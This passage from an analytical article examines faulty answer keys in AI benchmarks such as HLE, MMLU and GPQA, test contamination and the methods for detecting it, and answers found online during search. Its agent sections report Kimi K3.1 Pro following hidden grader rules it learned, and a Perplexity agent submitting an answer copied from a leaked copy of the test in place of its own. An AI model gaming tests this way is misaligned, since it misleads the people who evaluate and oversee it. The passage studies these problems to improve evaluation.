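Zhai and colleagues' numbers look much worse than the others partly because the 1,832 questions outside their accepted set include ones they could not verify as well as ones with wrong keys. They accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. They also limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle an answer reliably. Engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and miscellaneous subjects make up about 22% of HLE, or some 550 questions. Most of the unaccepted questions in these subjects were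 classed as uncertain because the team could not verify them.

Many of the 1,143 revisions also could not affect a model's score. Some corrected only the written justification, which graders ignore. In computer science, 95% of the faults in problem statements involved notation, formatting or terminology. In every subject, however, the most common fault in the answers was that they were incorrect, which accounted for 97% of answer faults in biology and medicine.

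Some of these errors are obvious. For a medical question about a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, the answer key gave the site of the damage as the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to the midbrain, where that nerve originates. They also found a formula in a mathematics answer key that gave wrong results for small cases anyone with the right training could work out.

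At least one correction is more debatable. In a technique called speculative decoding, one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share the second model would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors do the drafting and checking calculations differently and get slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who runs such systems could reasonably prefer the original.

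### Model scores on the repaired questions

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, averaging five runs. The middle columns of the table cover only questions whose problem or answer they changed. The last column is an estimate for all the other questions, calculated from Zhai and colleagues' results.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired | Other questions (estimate) |
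|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

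Scores rose by about 8 to 12 points on the full set and by 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. Dividing the first gain by the second gives the rough share of questions that were changed. For GPT-5.2, which gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, that share is 26%. The result is almost exactly 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. So the repairs changed the problem or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions, well below the 46% of HLE that the team revised in some way.

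Even with this many faulty questions, HLE ranked these seven models in the same order as its repaired version, except that the repaired version separated two that had been tied. This gives some support for using imperfect tests to rank models. But HLE was much less reliable as a measure of how much the models knew, and it exaggerated the gap between first and last place by about a point.

Wrong keys also made the models look overconfident, because a model could be 95% sure of a correct answer and still be marked wrong. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, on a scale from 0 to 100. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 on the full set and from 63 to 28 on the changed questions.

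### How far to trust the gains

One reason for caution about these results is that Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on the team that develops its Qwen models, and one of the models in the table is Qwen3-Max-Thinking. There is little sign that the repairs favoured it, since its gains of 8.2 and 34.3 points are in the middle of the range. Another reason is that the paper's abstract doesn't quite match its table. The abstract gives the average improvement as 7 to 10 points, but the table shows DeepSeek-V3.2 gaining 11.5. Two models also have identical original scores on both sets of questions, which may be a copying error.

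The use of models in the checking is a more serious concern. The proposed repairs drew partly on models' earlier answers, and the experts could choose a repair that a model had suggested. If several models made the same mistake, it could have influenced the new key, and similar models would then score higher on the repaired test. Zhai and colleagues treated agreement among models only as a hint and left the decision to experts. That reduces the risk, but an expert who has seen a plausible answer is more likely to accept it than one who works the problem out alone.

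Checkers also tend to look harder at questions that models fail. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong keys. On those 100, a model gives the true answer to 60, matches the wrong key on 20, and gives another wrong answer to the other 20. Correcting all 100 keys would add 60 marks to its score and remove 20, a net gain of four percentage points. If the checkers examine only the questions the model was marked wrong on, they miss the 20 wrong keys it matched, and its score rises by six percentage points even though every correction was right.

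Chance can add to this. If researchers select questions that a model failed, it would get some of them right on another attempt, so its score on them will rise even if nobody edits them. This effect is probably small here, because a model that answers a question correctly half the time has less than a 1% chance of failing it eight times in a row. Luck alone could not plausibly produce gains of 30 to 40 points.

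Every model in the table scored higher on the repaired questions than on the rest of the test. Grok 4.1 got 43% of the repaired questions right, compared with an estimated 24% of the others. This gap could mean that the new keys are biased towards the models' own answers, but it could also arise without such bias. A sound question had to be hard to get into HLE, while an easy question with a wrong key could get in because models' correct answers were marked wrong. Correcting the key would then raise their scores. The comparison group also still contains the uncertain questions, some of which probably have wrong keys that lower scores.

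A blind trial could separate these explanations. Experts who had seen neither the old nor the new answers would solve a sample of the repaired questions and an equal number of questions on which models' answers had matched the original key. If the experts' answers matched the new keys about as often as the unchanged ones, the higher scores would be much more convincing.

Until then, HLE's ceiling is uncertain but clearly below 100%. If all of the organisers' 15.4% were wrong keys, the ceiling would be about 85%. If a quarter of the keys were wrong, as one might infer from the number of changed questions, it would be about 75%, though many of those changes fixed only the wording. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 65.0% with tools is therefore closer to the ceiling than it looks. With 15.4% wrong keys and *m* = 0.1, it would correspond to 75% accuracy on the sound questions, if none of the answers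 came from pages that reproduce the test. The organisers expect models to reach this ceiling eventually, and plan to offer a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

### Relabelled versions of MMLU and GPQA

MMLU also contains many errors, but they have different causes. Some come from copying and formatting its online sources, and others from missing context. For a corrected version called MMLU-Redux, 14 experts rechecked 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions were faulty. That would put the highest possible score at about 93.5%.

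The rate of faults varies widely between subjects. In virology, the experts found faults in 57% of the questions they checked. In one of these, the stored answer for how to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa. A model's virology score on the original test is therefore a very poor measure of its knowledge of viruses, even if its overall MMLU score is roughly right.

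MMLU-Pro could have a higher proportion of faulty questions than MMLU, because its builders removed the MMLU questions that small models found easy. If 6.5% of MMLU's questions were faulty and none of those were among the 5,886 removed, about 10% of the remaining questions would be faulty. Later checking and new questions from other sources should have lowered this proportion. The best scores on MMLU-Pro have levelled off at 89.8%, which may reflect a ceiling of around 90%, but could also be because testers have stopped running it on new models.

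Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* summarises a 2026 audit of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, a test whose questions include images. It reports that up to 12% of the questions had formatting errors, wrong keys or more than one valid answer. It also says that the best models had stalled at 92% to 93% on GPQA Diamond because of these faults, and that their accuracy rose to about 98% on cleaned versions of the tests. Daily News does not name the auditor or explain how they decided which questions were faulty, so these figures are worth following up but can't yet establish an error rate.

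A ceiling of 92.5% on GPQA Diamond also fits poorly with later results. It implies that 7.5% of the answer keys, or about 15, are wrong. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, so even if it answered every sound question correctly, it would have to match about half of the wrong keys. It could have memorised them, but a lower error rate is a simpler explanation. If the model never matched a wrong key, at most 3.7% of the keys, or about seven, could be wrong.

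The rise to 98% is weak evidence as well. A model that answers 184 of 198 questions correctly scores 92.9%. If an auditor deletes ten of the 14 questions the model missed, its score rises to 97.9% (184 of 188), whether or not those ten questions were faulty. The audit would be more persuasive if the auditor had searched just as hard for faults in the 184 questions the model got right.

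## Test questions in training data

Memorised answers can lift a model's score above what its knowledge would earn, and even above the ceiling that wrong answer keys set for a test-taker who relies on knowledge alone. The gain depends on how many questions the model would otherwise have missed. Suppose that a model recalls the stored answer to a share *c* of the questions, and would get a share *a* of all the questions right without recalling anything. If the recalled questions are about as hard as the rest, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*, and memorisation has added

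gain = *c*(1 − *a*).

When *c* is 30%, a model that would have scored 40% gains 18 points, but one that would have scored 90% gains only three, or about six questions on GPQA Diamond. Leaked answers can therefore greatly inflate the scores of weak and middling models while barely changing those of the best ones.

### Routes into the training data

Developers copy much of their training text from public websites and code repositories, which can include the files of a public test. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) list this route in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, along with less direct ones such as blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that preserve a question's structure. MMLU was exposed from the start because its questions came from free online sources. A model could have been trained on many of them even if its developer never downloaded the test.

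The effect of a leak also depends on what the model saw. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question with its answer. Seeing only the question makes the wording familiar but doesn't reveal the answer. A forum thread in which chemists work through the problem could help a model more than the test file does, because it includes the reasoning as well as the answer.

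Developers can filter out documents that contain a test's exact text, but Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic questions may get through. Other models' outputs may also get through, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs can learn answers that the older model memorised. Translations escape the filter because a Chinese version of an English question shares almost no text with the original.

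After this first stage, called pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers. People who compile these sets may include test questions without recognising them. A few copies of test questions also make up a much larger share of a small set than of web-sized training data.

A model can also learn the specifics of a test through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If the practice tasks are nearly identical to the test's tasks, the model can learn solutions that work only on those tasks. It could even learn a hidden grading rule, because attempts that broke it would keep failing.

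### Contamination and benchmark-targeted tuning

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 study by researchers at Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, uses "benchleaking" only for cases in which test examples enter the training data. It uses "benchmaxxing", or benchmark-targeted tuning, for writing similar examples, training on the test's answer format, and guessing what the test's grader rewards.

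Contamination and targeted practice can be hard to tell apart. A reworded copy of a GPQA question is contamination, while a new question about the same reaction is targeted practice, and a synthetic question may fall anywhere between them. Practice can also teach real chemistry, so it is useful to check whether the model also improves on questions the developer did not have in mind.

### What happens when researchers plant the questions

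In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The number of copies ranged from zero to 3,162, and the models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns.

Including up to ten copies of the test problems in the training data made little difference to the share of problems solved. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly their maximum. The same number of copies raised larger models' scores more.

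MATH contains about 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and 21% of the smallest model's. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, 100 copies would make up only about 0.0014%. Frontier models are also thousands of times larger than these models and memorise more readily, so the threshold of 100 copies can't be assumed to apply to them.

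The improvement was limited to exact copies of the problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the problems but kept the numbers, or changed only the numbers, every model they tested fell back to about 0%, the same as models that had never seen the test. These small models had only memorised the problems, though a larger model might recognise a rephrased one.

The copies affected the models' probabilities much earlier than their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues measured loss, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the reference solutions, and fitted this curve to it:

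*L*(*C*, *R*) = *E*(*R*) + *C*₀(*R*) × *C*^(−*α*(*R*)).

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, *R* is the number of copies, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. *E* fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316, which is equivalent to the typical probability of each correct token rising from about 3% to 97%. With a single copy, almost every model had a lower loss than the curve predicts for unlimited training on clean text. That prediction extrapolates very far from only five small models, but the contrast with the scores still matters because it shows that a test can leave a clear statistical trace in a model without raising its score. Detecting contamination therefore does not by itself show that a result is inflated.

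Further training on new text weakens the effect of test answers planted in the training data. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models for up to 16 times as long on new text, the uncontaminated models got better at predicting the solutions and the heavily contaminated ones got worse. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar experiment with answers from seven benchmarks. More repetitions of the answers produced a larger gain, which faded with further training. With 144 repetitions, the gain was still statistically significant after further training five times as long as the standard amount for a model of that size. The smallest number of repetitions also had a significant effect at that point, but intermediate numbers did not, which suggests that some of the differences were due to chance.

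Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. This improved a model's predictions on the test if it had been trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, and worsened them if it had been trained on more. The heavily contaminated models appeared to be learning some mathematics while forgetting the memorised solutions.

A long solution is harder to recite from memory than a short one. If a model reproduces each token correctly 99% of the time, it will get through 100 tokens without an error 37% of the time, but through 400 tokens only 2% of the time. Randomness in the choice of words makes such errors more likely. Raising the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores at low contamination and cut them by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination. Multiple-choice tests offer much less protection against memorization,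 because the model only has to remember one option.

Leaks during fine-tuning can have a much larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. One version trained on 15,000 clean examples, another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each of six whole tests, and a third on 1.2 million clean examples. The GPQA Diamond column below is calculated from the average and the other five scores.

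| Fine-tuning data | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 41.7% | 21.7% | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the tests | 59.1% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 50.9% | 60.0% | 61.2% |

Three copies of the test questions in the training data raised the GPQA Diamond score by about 17 points, enough to beat a model trained on 120 times as many clean examples. By the formula above, we would expect this gain if the model recalled 30% of the answers.

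Accidental leaks in pre-training probably raise scores less. In the thesis *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, Mathis (2025) studied mathematics problems that had entered training data through routine text collection. Mathis found modest gains at some difficulty levels and thought contamination was unlikely to be the main cause of recent progress in mathematical reasoning.

### Searching for copied text

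The oldest way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test's questions. OpenAI did this for GPT-2 in 2019 by looking for runs of eight words that appeared in both. The method requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have. It also misses paraphrases, as *LastingBench* (2025) notes, and can wrongly flag questions that quote a well-known law or passage.

A test's makers can make its questions easier to find in training data by adding a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, to every file. Developers can then discard any document that contains the string, and a model that can reproduce it must have seen one of those documents or a copy. But someone who pastes a question into a blog post usually leaves out the marker, so a model's failure to produce the string is very weak evidence that it hasn't seen the questions.

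### Signs in a model's probabilities

An auditor who lacks the training data can still check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to a test's text. This check requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It is also unreliable for a single question, because a model can easily predict a simple or conventional sentence it has never seen.

LLM Dataset Inference compares whole sets of questions. An auditor calculates several measures of how familiar the model is with the suspect set and with a similar set that it cannot have seen. If the suspect set looks more familiar than chance would explain, the auditor concludes that the model trained on it. The two sets must otherwise be alike, because a difference in style or difficulty can also make the suspect set look more familiar.

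Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to replace the unseen set with imitation text from a small model trained to write it. A third method, CoDeC, places one example from a test before another. An example normally helps a model predict unfamiliar material, because it shows the format and vocabulary. If it often makes the predictions worse, the model may already have memorised the material. CoDeC's score is the share of questions for which the added example makes predictions worse.

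Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested all three methods on models whose training data is known. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. The following totals for each method are sums of the figures in their tables.

| Method | Correct | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | The comparison set differed from the suspect set |
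| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | A benchmark contains too little text to train a good imitator |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | It gave similar scores to seen and unseen parts of the same collection |

According to the same tables, a detector that always answered "not trained on this" would have been right about 220 times, more often than the three methods combined, though it would never have found any contamination. LLM Dataset Inference, the best of the three, found 23 of the 48 cases where the model had trained on the data and raised 14 false alarms in the 96 cases where it had not. Six of those false alarms involved OLMo 2, an open model that the method flagged as trained on MMLU and on a reading test called DROP.

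The conditions explain much of this. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference gave 12 correct answers out of 32 when Zarzecki and colleagues had only 2,000 texts from each source, and 23 out of 32 when the imitator had trained on nearly all of the source. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so auditing that test would be much harder than in either case. CoDeC did separate broad types of data, giving higher scores to pre-training text than to tests the model had never trained on. It is better suited to comparing many models on one test than to deciding whether a particular model was trained on it.

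Another approach pairs every question with a counterpart and compares the model's confidence on both. *LastingBench* describes one such method, PaCoST, which treats significantly higher confidence on the originals as a sign of contamination. The method depends on the counterparts being as clear and as easy as the originals.

The order of the questions can also reveal a leak. If a test file lists its questions in an arbitrary order, a model that wasn't trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than others. Oren and colleagues (2023) test this by comparing the probability a model assigns to the questions in their original order with the probabilities it assigns to many random orders. Without a leak, the original order would have a higher probability than all of 99 random ones only 1 time in 100. This test controls false alarms unusually well, but it misses a model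 that learned the questions from separate web pages or from a shuffled file.

### Filling in what is missing

An auditor who can see only a model's responses can give the model the first half of a test question and ask for the rest. An exact match suggests that the question was in the training data. But a model may also produce a match because the first half makes the second predictable, especially in a formulaic word problem, and a model trained not to recite may refuse or paraphrase even when the question was in its training data.

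Asking a model to guess a masked option removes some of that ambiguity. The auditor reveals the correct answer, hides one wrong answer, and has the model supply the hidden one. A chemist may know the right answer to a question but usually has no way of knowing how its author worded a particular wrong answer. Some options can still be inferred, however. In MMLU's Moral Scenarios, every question has the same four options, the possible combinations of "Wrong" and "Not wrong", so anyone who sees three can supply the fourth.

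### New and altered questions

A more direct approach is to test the model on questions it cannot have seen. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems made to match GSM8K, a popular test of grade-school arithmetic. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The comparison measures how much of the score depends on familiar questions, and it needs no access to the model's training data or probabilities.

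The main weakness of comparing scores on old and new questions is that the new questions may be harder. The comparison also works poorly for small tests and strong models. With 198 old and 198 new questions, a model that scores around 94% on the old ones has to score nearly five points lower on the new ones before the difference is statistically significant, and leaked answers may have raised its score by less than that.

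Altering the original questions takes less work than writing new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues fully exposed memorisation by rephrasing problems, but only because their models could do nothing but recite. A capable model may solve the altered version by reasoning, even if it had memorised the original. It may also fail an altered question whose original was not in its training data, because the new wording is confusing.

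Song and colleagues altered questions more unusually, by having a model relay them to copies of itself. In the clean condition, the model passed on each of 100 questions as fully as it could, and a second copy answered it. In the noisy condition, several copies each deleted part of the question, rewrote the rest and added irrelevant material, and a final copy answered from their combined versions. Many models did better in some noisy conditions than in the clean one. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that scattered clues triggered recall of memorized test material. The gains could also arise because several rewrites give the model more chances to interpret the question, and some may include useful reasoning. With 100 questions and several noisy conditions, some of the gains could also be due to luck. The result shows that these models' scores are sensitive to how a question is presented,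 but it is weak evidence of contamination.

### Base models that recite the next question

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* has much stronger evidence. The team tested four base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet turned into chat assistants. Evaluators usually give a base model a few solved examples followed by a new question. After answering, the model may write another question in the same format, because it has learned to continue text, but evaluators normally stop it before it does.

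The team let the models keep writing and compared the output with the rest of the test. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, with their reference solutions. It also reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble". The prompt contained none of this text, so the model could not have completed it from a half-shown question.

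The team counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the stored answer. They ignored differences in capitalization, spacing and the order of the options, but did not count paraphrases or equivalent answers as matches. They applied this rule to 20 benchmarks, including the ones below.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
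|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA, leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K, leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main, leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU, leaked | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Average score on 20 tests | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average Anti-Hack score | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

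ERNIE produced 155 of the 448 graduate-level questions in GPQA-Main (34.6%) word for word, with all four options and the right answer. It could hardly have produced so many unless they were in its training data.

A model can reproduce test text exactly without having memorized it. WinoGrande, for example, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the benchmark, but the team did not count this as evidence of leakage.

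Strict matching can miss leaks, because a model that reproduces none of a test may still have trained on it. The method works best if the training data contained the questions in their original order. A model that learned them from separate pages might never recite one after another. The team also limited each continuation on MMLU-Pro to 256 tokens, which leaves little room to reproduce a question with ten options.

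Requiring a match with the stored answer also hides some leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problem statements, but it reproduced both the statement and the required solution for only 6.1% of the problems. On GPQA-Main, 44.6% of the questions matched when the options and answer were ignored.

The Anti-Hack score marks every leaked question as wrong, whatever the model answered, and still counts it in the total. ERNIE's average falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first place to last. But this scoring treats the model as unable to answer any of those questions on its own, and many of them are easy for all four models.

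Dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of questions that did not leak gives the model's accuracy on those questions. ERNIE's results look quite different.

| Test | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on questions not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| MMLU | 86.9% | 80.6% | 87% |

On GPQA-Main, ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leak seems to have added about nine points to its overall score, not the 26 points that the Anti-Hack score deducts. ERNIE's accuracy on the questions that hadn't leaked is close to the 51% that DeepSeek's model scored on the whole test.

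The same calculation for all 20 tests gives ERNIE an average of about 84, still the highest of the four. That figure is probably too high, because some of the questions ERNIE did not reproduce may also have been in its training data. The Anti-Hack score is too low. ERNIE certainly trained on test questions, but these results can't show whether it should rank first, last or in between.

### Hidden rules and altered coding tasks

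The same study also covers finished models that work as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer. It uses Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to repeat two earlier investigations. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), the company released this model in October as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so any knowledge of a test that it has and Kimi K3 lacks must have come from the later training.

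Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, of R40 Research, examined attempts at Terminal-Bench, whose tasks have tests hidden from the agent. In 23.3% of its attempts, the new Kimi model treated a rule from those tests as if it were part of its instructions, while Kimi K3 never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of the rules, the new model still followed the old rule.

In one task, the agent has to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't give a range for any of the four voices, but the hidden test checks that each voice stays within a set range. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list the instructions, it included all four ranges.

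A music student could guess approximate ranges, so a single example is not conclusive. The comparison with the older model, Kimi K3, is more persuasive. During normal work, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3 in one. When the team wrote the start of the model's reasoning to lead it into listing its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules in 34 of 66 cases and Kimi K3 in six. Those six cases roughly indicate how often a model guesses such rules or an automatic judge wrongly detects one. Neither investigation shows whether the newer model read the tests or learned the rules through reinforcement learning.

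The other investigation concerns MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo made by changing the requirements or starting code of familiar programming tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. In the repeat study of 89 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The drops are consistent with tuning aimed at the benchmark, but the altered tasks may also be harder, which would also explain why the two drops are similar in size. The repeat study did not include a model known never to have trained on such tasks, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

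### An audit of MMLU

In March 2026, Reddy and Karmakar applied several detection methods to MMLU and six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B. They concluded that contamination was widespread, but some of their three experiments support that conclusion much more strongly than others.

The researchers first searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. Of the 513 questions, 71 (13.8%) met both conditions. This is decent evidence that part of MMLU is easy to find online, but a page that exists in 2026 may not have been in any model's training data. The rates for individual subjects are very uncertain because each is based on only nine questions. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, or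 six questions out of nine, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination added 5.4 points to scores in science and mathematics. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it, by multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, so the estimate depends on that factor.

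For the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions in two ways, once with different wording and once with key names replaced by descriptions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with the new wording and to 54.5% with the descriptions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost more than 13 points in both cases, while GPT-4o gained nine points with the new wording. The test-taker has to work out what each description refers to, so some loss is to be expected even from a model that had never seen MMLU. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average fall of 11.5 points where its breakdown by model gives 7.0, although both should describe the same responses.

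Scores fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, and Reddy and Karmakar link this to heavy contamination in those subjects. But they tested law with Professional Law and ethics with Moral Scenarios, and neither is among the 15 most contaminated subjects in their own list. They rely instead on high contamination rates in accounting and philosophy.

In the third experiment, 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation, meaning that a model recovered at least half the words of a hidden wrong option or filled in one missing word in the question. Most models found the missing word more than half the time. Reddy and Karmakar compare this with a chance rate of about 0.002%, the rate for someone picking words at random from a dictionary. But a biologist can complete "the ____ produces most of a cell's energy" without having seen the sentence before, so the fair comparison is with a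 knowledgeable reader. Exact recovery of a wrong option is better evidence of memorisation. Five of the models did this for 13% to 21% of the questions, although some of those options could be worked out from the others.

DeepSeek-R1 never recovered an option or a word exactly, but partly matched 76.6% of the hidden options. Reddy and Karmakar suggest that it stored the ideas in MMLU without the wording. A fault in processing its responses seems more likely. DeepSeek-R1 writes long reasoning before it answers. If the software compared all that text with a short option, it would find many shared words but no exact matches. The same fault could explain why the model scored only 29.2% on the original questions, barely better than guessing.

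### Can any method be relied on?

In a 2026 review of 55 studies, Nourbakhsh and colleagues concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) report this conclusion in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. It suits their argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but they accept that a compromised test does not show that a model lacks the ability being tested.

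Fu, Uzuner and colleagues examined 50 papers for *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* and found that methods for detecting test questions in training data rely on assumptions that may not hold in every setting. Mathis tried several techniques on naturally occurring contamination, and none reliably separated contaminated problems from clean ones, even when combined.

Suppose that 20% of the models an auditor examines have trained on a test, and that LLM Dataset Inference performs as it did in Zarzecki and colleagues' study, catching 48% of those models and wrongly flagging 15% of the rest. Only about 45% of the models it flags would have trained on the test. Among the models it clears, 13% would have, compared with 20% before the check. A flag or a clearance would be informative, but neither would justify accusing a developer or certifying a score.

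Contamination can sometimes be shown. Detection methods fail mostly when they have to find a faint statistical difference or prove that a model is clean. When a model recites a long passage exactly and the passage was not in the prompt, no delicate comparison is needed, and there is rarely a plausible explanation other than contamination. OpenAI found this kind of evidence for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, when leading models could reproduce some of the solutions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" together with the method used and the access the auditor had, which would keep readers from mistaking a failed search for proof that a model is clean.

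Combining detection methods may help to clean a test, even if it cannot settle whether a given model is contaminated. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) presents a filter that weighs several detectors together and limits the share of contaminated questions among those it keeps. If the limit is 10% and the filter keeps 150 questions, no more than about 15 of them should be contaminated on average. Guarantees like this normally require known examples that resemble the real cases, and Zarzecki and colleagues found that suitable examples were scarce.

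Some researchers conclude that open records of training data are still the most reliable basis for trusting a score, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* similarly calls for developers to publish reports on how they removed test questions. Only developers can search a closed model's training data directly. Even they would need to look beyond exact matches, since a paraphrase or a translated solution can reveal an answer without sharing a sentence with the test.

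## Answers found online during the test

A model that can search the web may find a test's answers online while taking it. This search-time leakage is easier to investigate than contaminated training data, because the software running the model can log every search and every page the model opens.

### Research and copying

HLE and GPQA are both on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. Users need permission to download either test, but someone with permission can still upload an open copy. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, reports several such copies, some with the test's marker string removed. Papers and blog posts also quote test questions, and homework sites and forums carry exam questions with their answers.

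A model asked to count the tendons on the hummingbird's tail bone could legitimately find a description of the bird's anatomy and work out the number. It could also find a page with HLE's question and answer, and copying the answer would earn the same mark. In one log from Han and colleagues' study, a research agent from the search company Perplexity had worked out its own answer to an HLE question but submitted the one it found in a copy of the test.

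A web page can contain the right answer to a test question but be unrelated to the test, because a short answer, such as the name of a hormone, appears on many ordinary pages. When Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for MMLU questions, the results contained the exact text of the answer for 25.3% of them, nearly twice the share they counted as contaminated.

The distinction is less clear when a question comes from a single published paper. PubMedQA, for example, consists of research questions based on abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers. A model that finds the abstract has found the source of the question, but a doctor with the same question would look for the same paper.

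HLE's organisers, Phan and colleagues, identified questions that a model answered correctly with search tools but incorrectly without them. They checked each one by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find, finishing in April 2025. This made HLE a better test of reasoning, but models with search tools could still find copies of the remaining questions that people posted later.

### The most that leaks can add

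Copied answers raise a score in the same way as memorised ones. If the answers to a share *q* of the questions leak, and the model would have solved a share *a* of those anyway, copying every leaked answer adds

inflation = *q*(1 − *a*).

If 3% of a test's questions have leaked (*q* = 3%), a model that would have solved 20% of them without the leak (*a* = 20%) gains up to 2.4 percentage points, and one that would have solved 95% gains up to 0.15. The gain may be smaller because a model may find a copy of the test without opening it, or may reject the answer. If the model gets a share *r* of the leaked questions right, its score is inflated by *q*(*r* − *a*).

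With search-time leakage, testers can estimate *q* from the search logs, and *a* by blocking the leaking pages and running the questions again.

### Leaks in search logs

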